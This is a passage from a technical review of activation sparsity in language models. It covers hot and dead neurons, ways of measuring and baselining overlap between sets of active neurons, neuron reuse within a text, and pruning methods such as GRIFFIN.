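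OPT's dead neurons may also be specific to its architecture or training. Li and colleagues found none in T5's first encoder layer, even though they used about a fiftieth as many tokens as were used for OPT, and a smaller sample should make more neurons appear dead.

Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the amount and variety of text. T5's least active neuron was active on about four tokens, and a test with a tenth of the data would probably have classed it as dead. If tokens were independent, 20 million tokens without activity would give 95% confidence that a neuron's true frequency of activation is below about one in 7 million. But tokens from the same text are related, so a neuron that responds to a rare language or an unusual file format could be active many times in one document and never in the rest of the data. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dead neurons may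 respond to patterns too rare to have appeared, and argue that this would support their view that early layers reserve neurons for specific patterns.

### Whether hot neurons stay hot

Hot neurons would be more useful to engineers if they stayed the same from text to text. Song and colleagues compared several datasets, including tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, and found that over 90% of the busiest fifth of neurons on one dataset were also in the busiest fifth on another. Two random sets of that size would share only about 20% of their neurons. The researchers conclude that the uneven firing is a property of the model rather than the dataset.

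In *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found more change over shorter stretches of text. They designed Hermes, a system that keeps hot neurons on a GPU and handles cold ones with small processors built into the memory modules. In LLaMA2-70B, about 52% of the neurons classed as hot at the start varied in their activity while the model generated text. The system was 1.63 times slower with a fixed division into hot and cold neurons than with an ideal division that changed as needed.

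The two results are compatible. A neuron might be active on 14% of tokens in every dataset, but on half the tokens of one paragraph and hardly any in the next. Averages over a whole dataset would hide this variation. The 52% is also not the share of neurons that stopped being hot, because a neuron that is active on 14% of tokens has to switch on and off, and its activity would vary over short stretches by chance even if its underlying frequency never changed.

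The slowdown is better evidence that a fixed set is inadequate, but it probably overstates how much the neurons' underlying firing frequencies change, because an ideal division can exploit every chance fluctuation and no real predictor could do that fully.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also state that about 20% of neurons account for 80% of the computation, which means that a hot neuron accounts for 16 times as much of it as a cold one, on average. The 20% figure is close to Song and colleagues' figure for OPT-30B but far below their 75% for LLaMA2-70B with SwiGLU, so it shouldn't be taken as a general fact about language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues mention replacing SiLU with ReLU to make LLaMA models sparse, and the modified model may have a much smaller hot set than the original.

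### Frequency in more recent work

Researchers have used activation frequency in several ways with newer models, but their results don't retest the power-law claim. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) counts a neuron in LLaMA3.1-70B as active when its activation function outputs a positive value. On a set of algebra problems, an average of about 820,000 neurons were active with ordinary prompts and about 790,000 with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model has about 2.3 million feedforward neurons (80 layers of 28,672), so roughly 35% were active in both cases. These averages could result from the same third of the neurons being active on every token or from a different third each time.

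*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the same above-zero rule but records how often each neuron is active in each programming language. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B counted as specific to a language only if it was active on more than 55.4% of that language's tokens. In T5's first encoder layer, even the most active neurons were active only about half the time. The high threshold isn't evidence that Llama relies more on a few neurons than T5 does, because values just above zero are common in SiLU models like Llama and the rule counts them the same as large ones.

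*VLM in a flash* (2025), which presents a method for running models that process both images and text, counts the most important 50% of neurons as active for each input. The method then sorts neurons by how often they are active and stores the frequently active ones next to each other to speed up reading from storage. This ordering would be a limited test of how concentrated the firing is, because when half the neurons are active for every input, it takes at least 40% of all neurons to account for 80% of activations.

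A proper comparison of ReLU and SwiGLU models would use the same rule to decide which neurons count as active in both, preferably one based on the size of each neuron's output, and would plot the curve at several thresholds. If the SwiGLU curve stayed near the diagonal even when only 5% of neurons counted as active, the difference would come from the models rather than the rule.

### Firing often, firing strongly and mattering

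A frequency count gives equal weight to all activations above the threshold. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.1 on 900 of 1,000 tokens is active 90 times as often as one with an activation of 20 on 10 tokens, but its summed activation is lower (90 versus 200).

Neither ranking measures how much the model depends on a neuron. If the first neuron's activation hardly changes from token to token, replacing it with a constant would barely affect the model. The second neuron's output may be large but have no effect on the answer. The only direct test is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation and measuring how much worse the model performs.

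Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each neuron in a LLaMA-2 7B feedforward layer adds to the output for a given token. Most were short and a few were long. When they dropped the weakest 70% of neurons for each token, the combined vector left out was about 20% as long as the layer's full output, and average benchmark performance fell by only about 1%. When they dropped 95%, performance fell by more than 5%. But the weakest 70% can be different neurons on every token, so this doesn't imply that a small set of neurons contributes most of the output across tokens.

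Some neurons stand out mainly for how strongly they fire, not how often. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, mainly to SwiGLU layers. Certain neurons in these layers have unusually large output weights, and their gate and linear input vectors point in almost the same direction, so both dot products grow together. If the token vector's component in that direction is positive, doubling it roughly quadruples the neuron's activation. A frequency count would treat this large activation the same as one just above the threshold.

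In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) rank neurons by the sum of their absolute activations over all tokens. They ran Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts each for question answering, summarising and translation, and took the top 40% of neurons in every layer for each task. Any two tasks shared 68% to 72% of these neurons, compared with 40% for random sets. The paper also reports an overlap between tasks of only 24% to 26% for sets it describes in almost the same way. That would be below chance, so the higher figure needs confirmation.

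They also tested whether the ranking identifies neurons that matter. They kept 70% of the neurons in most layers, chosen by score or at random, and ran the reduced models with CoreInfer, a method that computes only some of the available neurons for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test.

| Model | All neurons available | 70% chosen by score | 70% chosen at random |
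|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4% | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.6% | 35.7% | 29.7% |

In Llama, high-scoring neurons clearly mattered more than randomly chosen ones. Low-scoring neurons also mattered, since the model gave a third fewer correct answers without them. In Qwen, removing a random 30% of neurons lowered the result by only 3 points, so most of its neurons seem to have been dispensable on this test regardless of their score. However, Kabakibo and colleagues removed neurons in bulk, and a group can be dispensable even if one or two of its members are important for other inputs.

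## How overlap between sets of active neurons is measured

Researchers compare the sets of neurons active on two inputs and express how much they overlap as a number between 0 and 1. They use several formulas, which can give quite different values for the same two sets, and many papers call the result "overlap" whichever formula they use. The value expected by chance also varies, because it rises with the size of the sets and with the number of hot neurons. An overlap of 0.2 may therefore be far above chance in one study and below it in another.

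### Formulas for two sets

For two active sets A and B, write |A| for the number of neurons in A, A∩B for the neurons in both sets, and A∪B for the neurons in at least one of them. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), is

J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

For two sets of active neurons A and B, the containment of A in B is the share of A's neurons that are also in B, |A∩B| / |A|. The Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), divides the number of shared neurons by the average size of the two sets. Both measures are 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common.

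Suppose A has four neurons, B has six, and they share three. The union has seven, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43. The containment of A in B is 75%, the containment of B in A is 50%, and the Dice coefficient is 0.6.

A difference in size between two sets limits how high their Jaccard index can be. If A has 100 neurons and B has 400, including all of A's, the containment of A in B is 1 but the Jaccard index is 0.25. This matters for rules that let the number of active neurons vary, such as a magnitude threshold or top-p, because a text that activates many neurons will have a low Jaccard index with a text that activates few, even if the larger set contains the smaller one.

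Top k avoids this problem, and it makes the formulas easy to convert. If both sets have k neurons and the containment is c, they share ck neurons. The union has k + k − ck = (2 − c)k neurons, so

J = ck / ((2 − c)k) = c / (2 − c)

If two sets have the same size, their Dice coefficient equals their containment c, the fraction of each set's neurons that are also in the other. Their Jaccard index is J = c/(2 − c), so a containment of 70% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Rearranging gives c = 2J/(1 + J), so if the Jaccard index is 0.70, each set shares about 82% of its neurons with the other.

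The definition of overlap changes how large a result looks. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) takes the 500 neurons that respond most selectively to a concept in each of several languages, and divides the number shared by two languages by 500. This gives a containment of about 17%, while the Jaccard index for the same sets would be 0.09.

### Several sets, and activations of different sizes

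For three or more sets, the Jaccard index is the number of neurons that appear in every set divided by the number that appear in at least one. Adding another set can only lower the index or leave it unchanged, because the intersection can't grow and the union can't shrink. An index for three tasks therefore can't be compared with an index for two.

*RACE* (2026) uses the three-set version to compare the top 1% of neurons for mathematics, programming and general text. In one setting the index is 0.085 for MLP neurons and 0.264 for neurons in the attention part of the model. The paper interprets 0.085 to mean that about 8.5% of the selected MLP neurons are shared, which is correct as a share of the neurons selected for at least one of the three domains. The shared neurons are a larger fraction of those selected for any one domain, between about 12% (if every other selected neuron belongs to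 exactly two sets) and 22% (if none does).

Turning activations into sets discards their sizes. Weighted Jaccard keeps them by computing

Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's absolute activations on the two inputs. Cosine similarity divides Σ aᵢbᵢ by the product of the lengths of the two activation vectors. If every activation is 0 or 1, weighted Jaccard is the same as the ordinary Jaccard index, and cosine similarity equals containment for sets of equal size.

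With real activations, the measures can give very different results. For example, two inputs might both activate one neuron at 100, while each also activates 100 other neurons at 1, none of which are shared. The ordinary Jaccard index is then 1/201, or 0.005, while weighted Jaccard is 0.33 and cosine similarity is 0.99. Cosine similarity is high because the one shared neuron accounts for nearly all of each input's squared activation. Some neurons in SwiGLU models have extremely large activations, so a high cosine similarity may reflect only a handful of neurons.

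The measures also differ in how they handle scale and sign. If every activation is twice as large on one input as on another, the two inputs have a cosine similarity of 1 and a weighted Jaccard of 0.5. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on one input and −5 on another, this counts as full agreement in weighted Jaccard but as opposition in cosine similarity. The sign of a gated neuron is partly a convention, but reversing it flips the neuron's activation on both inputs, so the product of the two activations and the cosine similarity stay the same.

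### The overlap of random sets

Two random sets also overlap. If A and B are random and each contains a fraction s of the layer's neurons, each neuron in A has probability s of being in B, so the expected containment is s. The conversion formula then gives a Jaccard index of about s/(2 − s).

| Share of neurons in each set | Containment by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |
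| 10% | 10% | 0.053 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |

The formula is approximate, because the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives the exact version, which it applies to sets of ten attention heads. If two sets of k elements come from a pool of n, the probability that they share exactly x elements follows the hypergeometric distribution:

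P(x) = C(k, x) · C(n − k, k − x) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Two sets of k elements that share x of them have a Jaccard index of x/(2k − x), and weighting each possible index by its probability gives the exact expected value. Adding the probabilities of the observed overlap and all larger overlaps gives a p-value, the probability that random sets would overlap at least as much as the observed ones.

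The approximation is accurate enough for sets of thousands of neurons, but the overlap between small sets varies a lot from pair to pair. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two random sets of 100 share one neuron on average. More than a third of such pairs share none, and about one pair in 300 shares five or more, which gives a Jaccard index at least five times the expected value. Estimating the typical overlap between small sets therefore requires many pairs.

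Some papers report overlap as a multiple of the value expected by chance, but this multiple depends heavily on set size. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the parts of BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human text. Their "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, not feedforward neurons, but overlap is calculated the same way. For each of six text generators, a simple classifier consistently selected between 45 and 62 of 9,216 entries. The sets for different generators had an average Jaccard index of about 0.07, roughly 24 times chance, but two sets with that index share only about 14% of their entries, or around seven. Two sets that each contain 40% of a layer can't exceed four times chance, even if they are identical.

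Overlap can also fall below chance. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) selects the top 2% of neurons for each of several languages in three models, and the Jaccard index never exceeds 0.003 for any pair. The paper describes the sets as almost completely disjoint, but random sets of this size would also be almost disjoint, with an index of about 0.010. A rule that picks neurons for being more active in one language than in others would push overlap below that level, whether or not the model processes the languages separately. The paper also finds an index of 0.0115 to 0.0162 between biomedicine and elementary science, and attributes the higher overlap to shared biological content. That is only 1.1 to 1.6 times chance, so a few hot neurons could also explain it.

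Measured overlap also depends on the size of the units compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the parts of a model that matter for different tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, one method of selecting whole components gives Jaccard indices of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks. When the units are neurons, the index is at most 0.19 in any of the models tested, except between two closely related sets of science questions. Two tasks can depend on the same feedforward layer but use different neurons in it, so high overlap between components is weak evidence of overlap between neurons.

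### Hot neurons raise overlap without modules

The random baseline gives every neuron the same chance of being active, but real neurons have very unequal activation frequencies. If neuron i is active on a share fᵢ of inputs, two independent inputs both activate it with probability fᵢ². The expected number of shared neurons is the sum of these squares, Σ fᵢ². Squaring gives the most active neurons far more weight. A neuron active on 90% of inputs adds 0.81 to the sum, as much as 324 neurons that are each active on 5%.

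In a layer of 10,000 neurons with 500 active on each input, each neuron is active on 5% of inputs if all are active equally often. Two inputs then share 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 active neurons on average. The union of the two active sets has 1,000 − 25 = 975 neurons, so the Jaccard index is about 0.026.

Now suppose that 200 of the neurons are active on 90% of inputs. They account for 180 of the 500 active neurons on an average input. The other 9,800 neurons share the remaining 320 places, so each is active on about 3.3% of inputs. The expected overlap becomes:

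- 200 × 0.9² = 162 hot neurons in common
- 9,800 × 0.0327² ≈ 10 other neurons in common

Two inputs now share about 172 neurons, and the Jaccard index is 172/828, or about 0.21. That is eight times the value for equal frequencies, although sparsity is still 95%, the neurons are active independently of one another, and the layer has no modules. Removing the 200 hot neurons lowers the index to 0.017.

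A uniform random baseline would make the overlap of 0.21 look highly significant. The comparison would justify rejecting the idea that all neurons are equally active, but it alone wouldn't show that particular inputs activate particular groups of neurons.

### Better baselines

A frequency-matched baseline keeps each neuron's activation frequency and randomises which neurons are active together. One way to build it is to swap neurons between the active sets recorded for different inputs. If one input activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates 3 and 4, swapping 2 and 4 gives {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each swap preserves the number of active neurons per input and the number of inputs on which each neuron is active, and many swaps remove most of the relationships between neurons.

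The swaps don't change the average number of shared neurons over all pairs of inputs, because that average depends only on how often each neuron is active. This baseline is therefore useful only for particular pairs or groups, such as when testing whether two French texts share more neurons than the neurons' frequencies predict. It can't show whether the average overlap across a whole dataset is surprisingly high. It is also the wrong comparison for an engineer deciding which neurons to keep in fast memory, who wants to find the hot neurons and so has no reason to subtract their effect.

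When researchers select neurons from a whole model, they also need to account for differences between layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that neurons with very high activation frequencies were mostly in the first quarter of the network. A rule that ranks neurons by frequency would therefore select many from the same few layers for any input. Suppose a model has two layers of 1,000 neurons each, and a rule selects 200 neurons for each of two inputs, all from the second layer. Two random sets of 200 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05 if drawn from both layers, but about 0.11 if drawn from the second layer alone. A layer-matched baseline draws as many neurons from each layer as the real set contains, so researchers don't mistake the overlap expected from using the same layer for a tendency to use the same neurons within it.

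Inputs can also activate the same neurons because the inputs themselves are similar. Two Python programs share many tokens, so they will produce similar activations even in an untrained network. To measure how much overlap arises this way, researchers can run the same inputs through a randomly initialised model and compare equal-sized sets of neurons. The sets must be the same size because chance overlap rises with the fraction of neurons that are active. An untrained ReLU layer has about half its neurons active, which gives a chance Jaccard index of 0.33, whereas a trained layer may have only 3% active.

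*Modularity in Transformers* (2024) compared overlaps in trained and untrained models, using a vision transformer and Mistral 7B. It found that the two sets of overlaps were correlated, though training also changed them considerably. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with common automatic interpretability scores, which don't separate trained models from random ones. It also found that passing word vectors through an untrained two-layer network made them look more like combinations of a few sparse features. An overlap pattern is therefore better evidence of something the model learned if the pattern is missing, or much weaker, in a random model.

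A label permutation test checks whether a proposed grouping of tasks is related to the overlap between their sets of neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied it to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of feedforward neurons with the highest estimated importance. The Jaccard index averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

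They then shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time, which gave a p-value below 0.0001. Neurons that are important for every task can't produce this result, because the shuffles leave the active sets unchanged. Shared wording or question formats could produce it, since a domain may contain several versions of nearly the same task. For example, Han's team included sums written in digits and similar sums written in words. They ran separate controls for similarity of meaning.

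Even the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times the 0.05% expected if neurons were selected uniformly at random. Concentration of the selected neurons in the same layers could explain some of this, but probably not much. If all of them were in the same quarter of the layers, each set would contain 0.4% of the neurons there, and the overlap expected by chance would still be only 0.2%. It is more likely that some neurons matter for tasks in several domains.

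All these baselines estimate how much overlap to expect without the relationship under study. Another useful reference is the overlap between repeated measurements of the same thing. When Blicharz and Grunwald repeated their selection on different splits of the data for one generator, the average Jaccard index was between 0.67 and 0.76, so sampling variation alone prevented perfect agreement. Entirely separate samples would probably have agreed less, because any two of their training splits shared most of their texts.

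### Two overlap figures in SelectInfer

In SelectInfer, Kabakibo and colleagues report an overlap between tasks of 68–72% in one place and 24–26% in another, apparently for the same top 40% of neurons. Alongside the higher figure, they give about 60% for all three tasks together. The choice of formula could also matter for the discrepancy between the two ranges.

The paper doesn't state a formula for overlap, so each figure could be a containment or a Jaccard index:

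| Reported overlap | If containment (40% by chance) | If Jaccard index (0.25 by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 68–72% | Well above chance | Well above chance, equal to 81–84% containment |
| 24–26% | Well below chance | At chance, equal to 39–41% containment |

The lower range almost exactly matches the Jaccard index expected by chance for sets of this size. If the range is a Jaccard index, the top neurons for two tasks overlap no more than random sets would, which contradicts the higher figure under either formula. Using different formulas for the two comparisons wouldn't explain the difference, because 70% containment is equivalent to a Jaccard index of 0.54.

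Alternatively, the researchers may have removed the neurons common to all three tasks before making the second comparison. If the higher figures are containments, about 60% of each task's set belongs to all three tasks, which leaves 40%. Another 8–12% of the set is shared with one particular other task, which is 20–30% of the remainder, with a midpoint of 25%. Removing the common neurons would also fit the paper's aim of identifying task-specific neurons, but the text doesn't mention removing any.

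The set size is uncertain as well. Kabakibo's team first say that their within-task comparison uses the top 40% of neurons, but later refer to the same results with a setting of 30%. At 30%, the overlap expected by chance would be 30% for containment and 0.18 for the Jaccard index, neither close to 24–26%. The 40% and 30% settings may come from different procedures that the paper describes too briefly to tell apart. The match with chance doesn't prove an error, and only the code or the neuron sets could settle the question. Until then, the 24–26% figure is weak evidence that each task has its own neurons.

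### Comparing overlap within and between groups

One can measure structure more directly by subtracting one overlap from another. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, defines the Jaccard gap as

gap = J(within) − J(between)

J(within) is the average index for pairs of inputs from the same group, such as a language, subject or kind of task, and J(between) is the average for pairs from different groups. If J(within) is much larger than J(between), it means that the active neurons depend on the group.

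The following table applies this to three made-up layers, each with 10,000 neurons and about 500 active per input. Two are from the hot-neuron example. In the third, inputs come in 20 equally common kinds, each activating its own separate set of 500 neurons.

| Layer | All pairs of inputs | Within groups | Between groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies, no modules | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0 |
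| 200 hot neurons, no modules | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 20 separate groups of neurons | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The layer with perfectly separate groups has a low average overlap because 19 out of 20 pairs of inputs are of different kinds. The layer with hot neurons has no groups, but its average overlap is four times as high. The gap between the overlap for inputs of the same kind and the overlap for inputs of different kinds correctly distinguishes the two layers.

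Leon measured the index in small networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. These are not transformers, but they show both patterns. One task was to compute the product of three of 40 inputs, each either 1 or −1. In one version of the network, the index was 0.943 for inputs with the same answer and 0.932 for inputs with different answers. About 83% of the neurons were dead, and the rest were active on roughly four-fifths of inputs, so almost any two inputs had similar active sets. The other task used inputs from four clusters, and one version of the network had an index of 0.401 within clusters and 0.173 between them. Overlap was much lower than in the first network, but it depended far more on whether the two inputs came from the same group.

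Hot neurons can't create a gap by themselves, but they can make one look smaller. Suppose that 450 of the 500 active neurons are the same for every input, and the other 50 are shared by all inputs in a group but by none outside it. The index is 1 within groups and 450/550, or 0.82, between them, so the gap is only 0.18. Without the 450 always-active neurons, it would be 1. The gap is therefore worth calculating both with and without the hottest neurons.

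The comparison also has to use the same amount of data within and between groups. Kabakibo and colleagues divided the prompts for each task into ten chunks of ten and found an average overlap between chunks of 58.6% for question answering and 69.5% for summarising. These figures are not clearly higher than the 68–72% they report between tasks, but they are about 33 to 45 percentage points higher than 24–26%. The 68–72% came from 100 prompts per task, however, and smaller samples give noisier rankings, which lowers the overlap within tasks. A fair test would compare chunks of ten prompts from the same task with chunks of ten from different tasks, using one formula throughout.

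To identify the groups of neurons behind a gap between groups of inputs, researchers need to compare neurons with one another, either through measures such as the modularity score Q or by applying the Jaccard index to pairs of neurons. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, represents each neuron by the set of inputs that activate it. The index for two neurons is then the number of inputs that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. Frequent activation again raises the overlap expected by chance. Two independent neurons have an expected index of about 0.82 if each is active on 90% of inputs, but only 0.005 if each is active on 1%.

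## Reuse of neurons within a single text

If the tokens of one text activate mostly the same neurons, a program could select those neurons while the model processes the prompt and skip the others while it generates the answer. The shared neurons might also respond to something that runs through the whole text, such as its topic. But hot neurons are active in every text, so some reuse would occur even if no neuron responded to anything specific to the text.

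### Neurons still unused after many tokens

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured reuse with aggregated sparsity, the share of neurons that are inactive on all of the first t tokens of a text. For one token, it equals ordinary activation sparsity. It cannot rise as the text goes on, because a neuron counts as used after a single activation.

In OPT-6.7B, about half the neurons were still unused after the first 150 tokens of WikiText prompts. About 97% of the model's neurons are inactive on any one token. If each token activated a random 3%, independently of the other tokens, only about 1% of neurons (0.97¹⁵⁰) would still be unused after 150 tokens. The tokens therefore reuse neurons far more than they would in that case.

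However, 1% is too low a baseline, partly because layers differ in sparsity. If half the layers were 99% sparse and half 95%, the average would still be 97%, but independent draws would leave 11% of the neurons unused. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because Mirzadeh and colleagues calculated the baseline separately for layers 8 and 24, and in both layers more neurons stayed unused than the baseline predicted.

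Neurons in the same layer also differ in how often they are active. If neuron i is active on a share fᵢ of tokens and activations are independent across tokens, it remains unused after t tokens with probability (1 − fᵢ)ᵗ. The expected share of unused neurons is the average of this probability over all neurons. Rarely active neurons raise the average by more than hot neurons lower it. In the earlier estimate for OPT-30B, 17% of neurons were active on about 14% of tokens and the rest on about 0.7%. With those frequencies, just under 30% of neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens, even if each token's active neurons were independent of those for earlier tokens.

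OPT-30B is a larger model and the estimate is rough, but it suggests that stable differences in how often neurons activate could produce more than half of the gap between 1% and 50%. One could isolate the effect of the text by comparing 150 tokens from one text with 150 tokens from 150 different texts. If half the neurons also stayed unused across the mixed tokens, the reuse would be a general property of the model.

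Mirzadeh and colleagues ran OPT-6.7B on 128 tokens, then alternated between loading weights as usual for 16 tokens and using only weights already in memory for the next 16. Perplexity rose slightly, but it rose much more when they kept a random selection of neurons instead.

Reuse also helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model has to load only the neurons that at least one of these tokens activates. If each token activated neurons independently at 97% sparsity, 61% of neurons would stay unused over 16 tokens but only 14% over 64, so the benefit would soon disappear. With the reuse that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed, skipping unused neurons made speculative decoding 1.27 times faster for 16 tokens and 1.14 times faster for 64.

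### Flocking

Aggregated sparsity doesn't work for SwiGLU models, because nearly every neuron has a nonzero activation on the first token. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, looked instead at how large each neuron's activation is relative to the rest of the layer. They found that the neurons with relatively large activations tend to stay the same throughout a text, and named this flocking. To find these neurons and compare them between texts, they did the following in each layer:

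1. Divide each token's activation vector by its length, so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.
2. For each neuron, add up the squares of these relative activations over all the tokens and take the square root. This is the neuron's score for the text.
3. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores.
4. Calculate the Jaccard index between the top-k sets of different texts.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (3, 4, 0) on one token and (30, 0, 40) on the next. Dividing each vector by its length (5 and 50) gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The neurons' scores are 0.85, 0.8 and 0.8. Neuron 1 ranks first because it is fairly strong on both tokens. Without the division, the second token would almost entirely determine the ranking, and neuron 3 would come first.

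A high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is active throughout the text. A neuron that accounts for the entire sum of squared activations on one token in 100, and none of it on the others, has the same score as one that accounts for 1% on every token. The evidence for persistence comes from heat maps with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, these maps contain vertical streaks, which means the same neurons have relatively large activations on one token after another. Dong and colleagues saw streaks in nearly all layers, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama.

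Different WikiText samples had dissimilar top-k sets in the vast majority of layers, except when k was large, which by itself raises the Jaccard index. Neurons that are strong in every text would appear in every set, so the low overlap at smaller k means that at least some of the neurons that persist in one text do so because of something about that text. Some of the difference between sets could also be noise. Comparing two halves of the same text could give an estimate of that noise.

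This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that the most active neurons are largely the same from one dataset to the next. A dataset contains many texts, so neurons that are strongly active in only a few of them have little effect on its average.

### Generating text with neurons chosen from the prompt

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model can generate an answer using only the feedforward neurons that activate strongly on the prompt. Their method, GRIFFIN, runs the prompt through the full model and scores every neuron. It then keeps only the highest-scoring half of each feedforward layer's neurons while generating the whole answer. It needs no training and selects neurons once per prompt.

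GRIFFIN's baseline was static magnitude pruning, which ranks neurons by the length of their input weight vectors and so keeps the same half for every text. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, Llama 2 7B scored 77.4 with all its neurons, 77.2 with GRIFFIN and 56.6 with magnitude pruning. Gemma 7B scored 79.0, 78.5 and 2.9 in the same three conditions.

These gaps exaggerate the benefit of choosing neurons for each text, because magnitude pruning doesn't use activations. Dong and colleagues also used GRIFFIN's scores, which are based on activations, to make fixed selections of neurons. The table gives results for XSum, in which the model summarises a news article. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the summary shares with one written by a person.

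| Neurons used to write the summary | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Half, chosen by input weights | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| Half, chosen from one example article | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| Half, chosen from all prompts in the dataset together | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Half, chosen from 16 prompts at a time | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| Half, chosen from each prompt separately | 24.8 | 25.9 |

Selecting one set of neurons for the whole dataset achieves about 90% of GRIFFIN's gain over magnitude pruning in Llama and 86% in Gemma. Selecting neurons separately for each prompt adds only 1.5 points in Llama and 3.4 in Gemma. Most of the neurons that matter for summarising one news article therefore seem to matter for summarising others too. A fixed selection might do worse on a more varied dataset, because here the texts are all news articles and the prompts all ask for summaries.

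Half of a layer's neurons is also a lot to keep. The developers of Prox found that the right 30% was nearly enough for each token, so a fixed half can leave out some of a token's most useful neurons and still contain many of them. GRIFFIN's success therefore doesn't imply that each text relies on a small module.

### Shuffled and random text

Flocking does not seem to depend on a text's meaning. In an appendix experiment, Dong and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a WikiText sample, the same tokens in shuffled order, and a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. In the layer they examined, the streaks appeared in all three and were perhaps even more consistent in the shuffled and random sequences.

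A shared topic therefore isn't necessary for neurons to persist. Dong and colleagues suggest that something within language makes activations more varied, and leave its cause to future work. The model may process nonsense in much the same way from token to token, whereas real sentences move between names, grammar and facts. The streaks might also come from neurons that activate strongly on almost any input. Comparing the top neurons for two different random sequences would help test this, because such neurons would appear in both sets.

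### Neighbouring tokens

Even when a text uses a limited set of neurons, two neighbouring tokens may share few of them. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the reuse ratio. If Aᵢ is the set of neurons active on token i, the ratio for a window of k earlier tokens is

|Aᵢ ∩ (Aᵢ₋₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵢ₋ₖ)| / |Aᵢ|

This is the fraction of the current token's active neurons that were also active for at least one of the previous k tokens. An engineer who keeps those earlier neurons in fast memory would have to load only the current token's remaining neurons.

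Zhang and colleagues measured the reuse ratio, the share of a token's active neurons that were also active on the previous token, in their 1.3-billion-parameter models. They set thresholds that made each model about 95% sparse. In the squared-ReLU model, the ratio was about 0.05 in a layer with about 2% of its neurons active and about 0.3 in a layer with 7% active. If all neurons in a layer fired independently and equally often, the ratios would be 0.02 and 0.07, so both layers reused neurons more than this baseline predicts. In the sparser layer, however, about 95% of a token's active neurons had been inactive on the previous token.

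Extending the window from one token to five doubled the overall reuse ratio. If neurons activated independently and equally often, the ratio would have grown almost fivefold in a very sparse layer. The smaller increase suggests that a token tends to share the same neurons with several of its predecessors, or that it shares fewer neurons with those further back.

A made-up layer shows how low reuse between neighbours can go with high reuse in the text as a whole. Suppose that the layer has 10,000 neurons, that a text uses a pool of 4,000 of them, and that each token activates a random 200 from the pool:

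- Two neighbouring tokens share 200/4,000 of their active neurons, or 5%.
- After 150 tokens, the text has used practically the whole pool and none of the other 6,000 neurons, so 60% of the layer is unused.
- If each token had drawn its 200 neurons from the whole layer, neighbours would share 2%, and about 5% of the layer would be unused.

A three-percentage-point change between neighbours thus corresponds to a 55-point change in aggregated sparsity. Neither measure shows whether the pool is specific to the text or the same for all texts.

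Which neurons are active depends on the token. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers might be active on every number in a text and on none of the words in between. Heat maps in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) show important neurons repeatedly reactivating while two reasoning models work on mathematics and science questions. The maps include only neurons with a high average activation, so some recurrence is expected.

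Liu, Zhao and colleagues report much higher figures for neighbouring tokens. In LLaMA-13B and Falcon-40B, the similarity between their active neurons was over 90%. It dropped to about 70% for tokens more than ten positions apart and hardly fell further beyond 25. Lower sparsity may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results, since larger active sets overlap more. The similarity formula could also raise the figures if it counts neurons that are inactive on both tokens as agreement, because two random sets that each contain 10% of a layer would then agree on 82% of its neurons.

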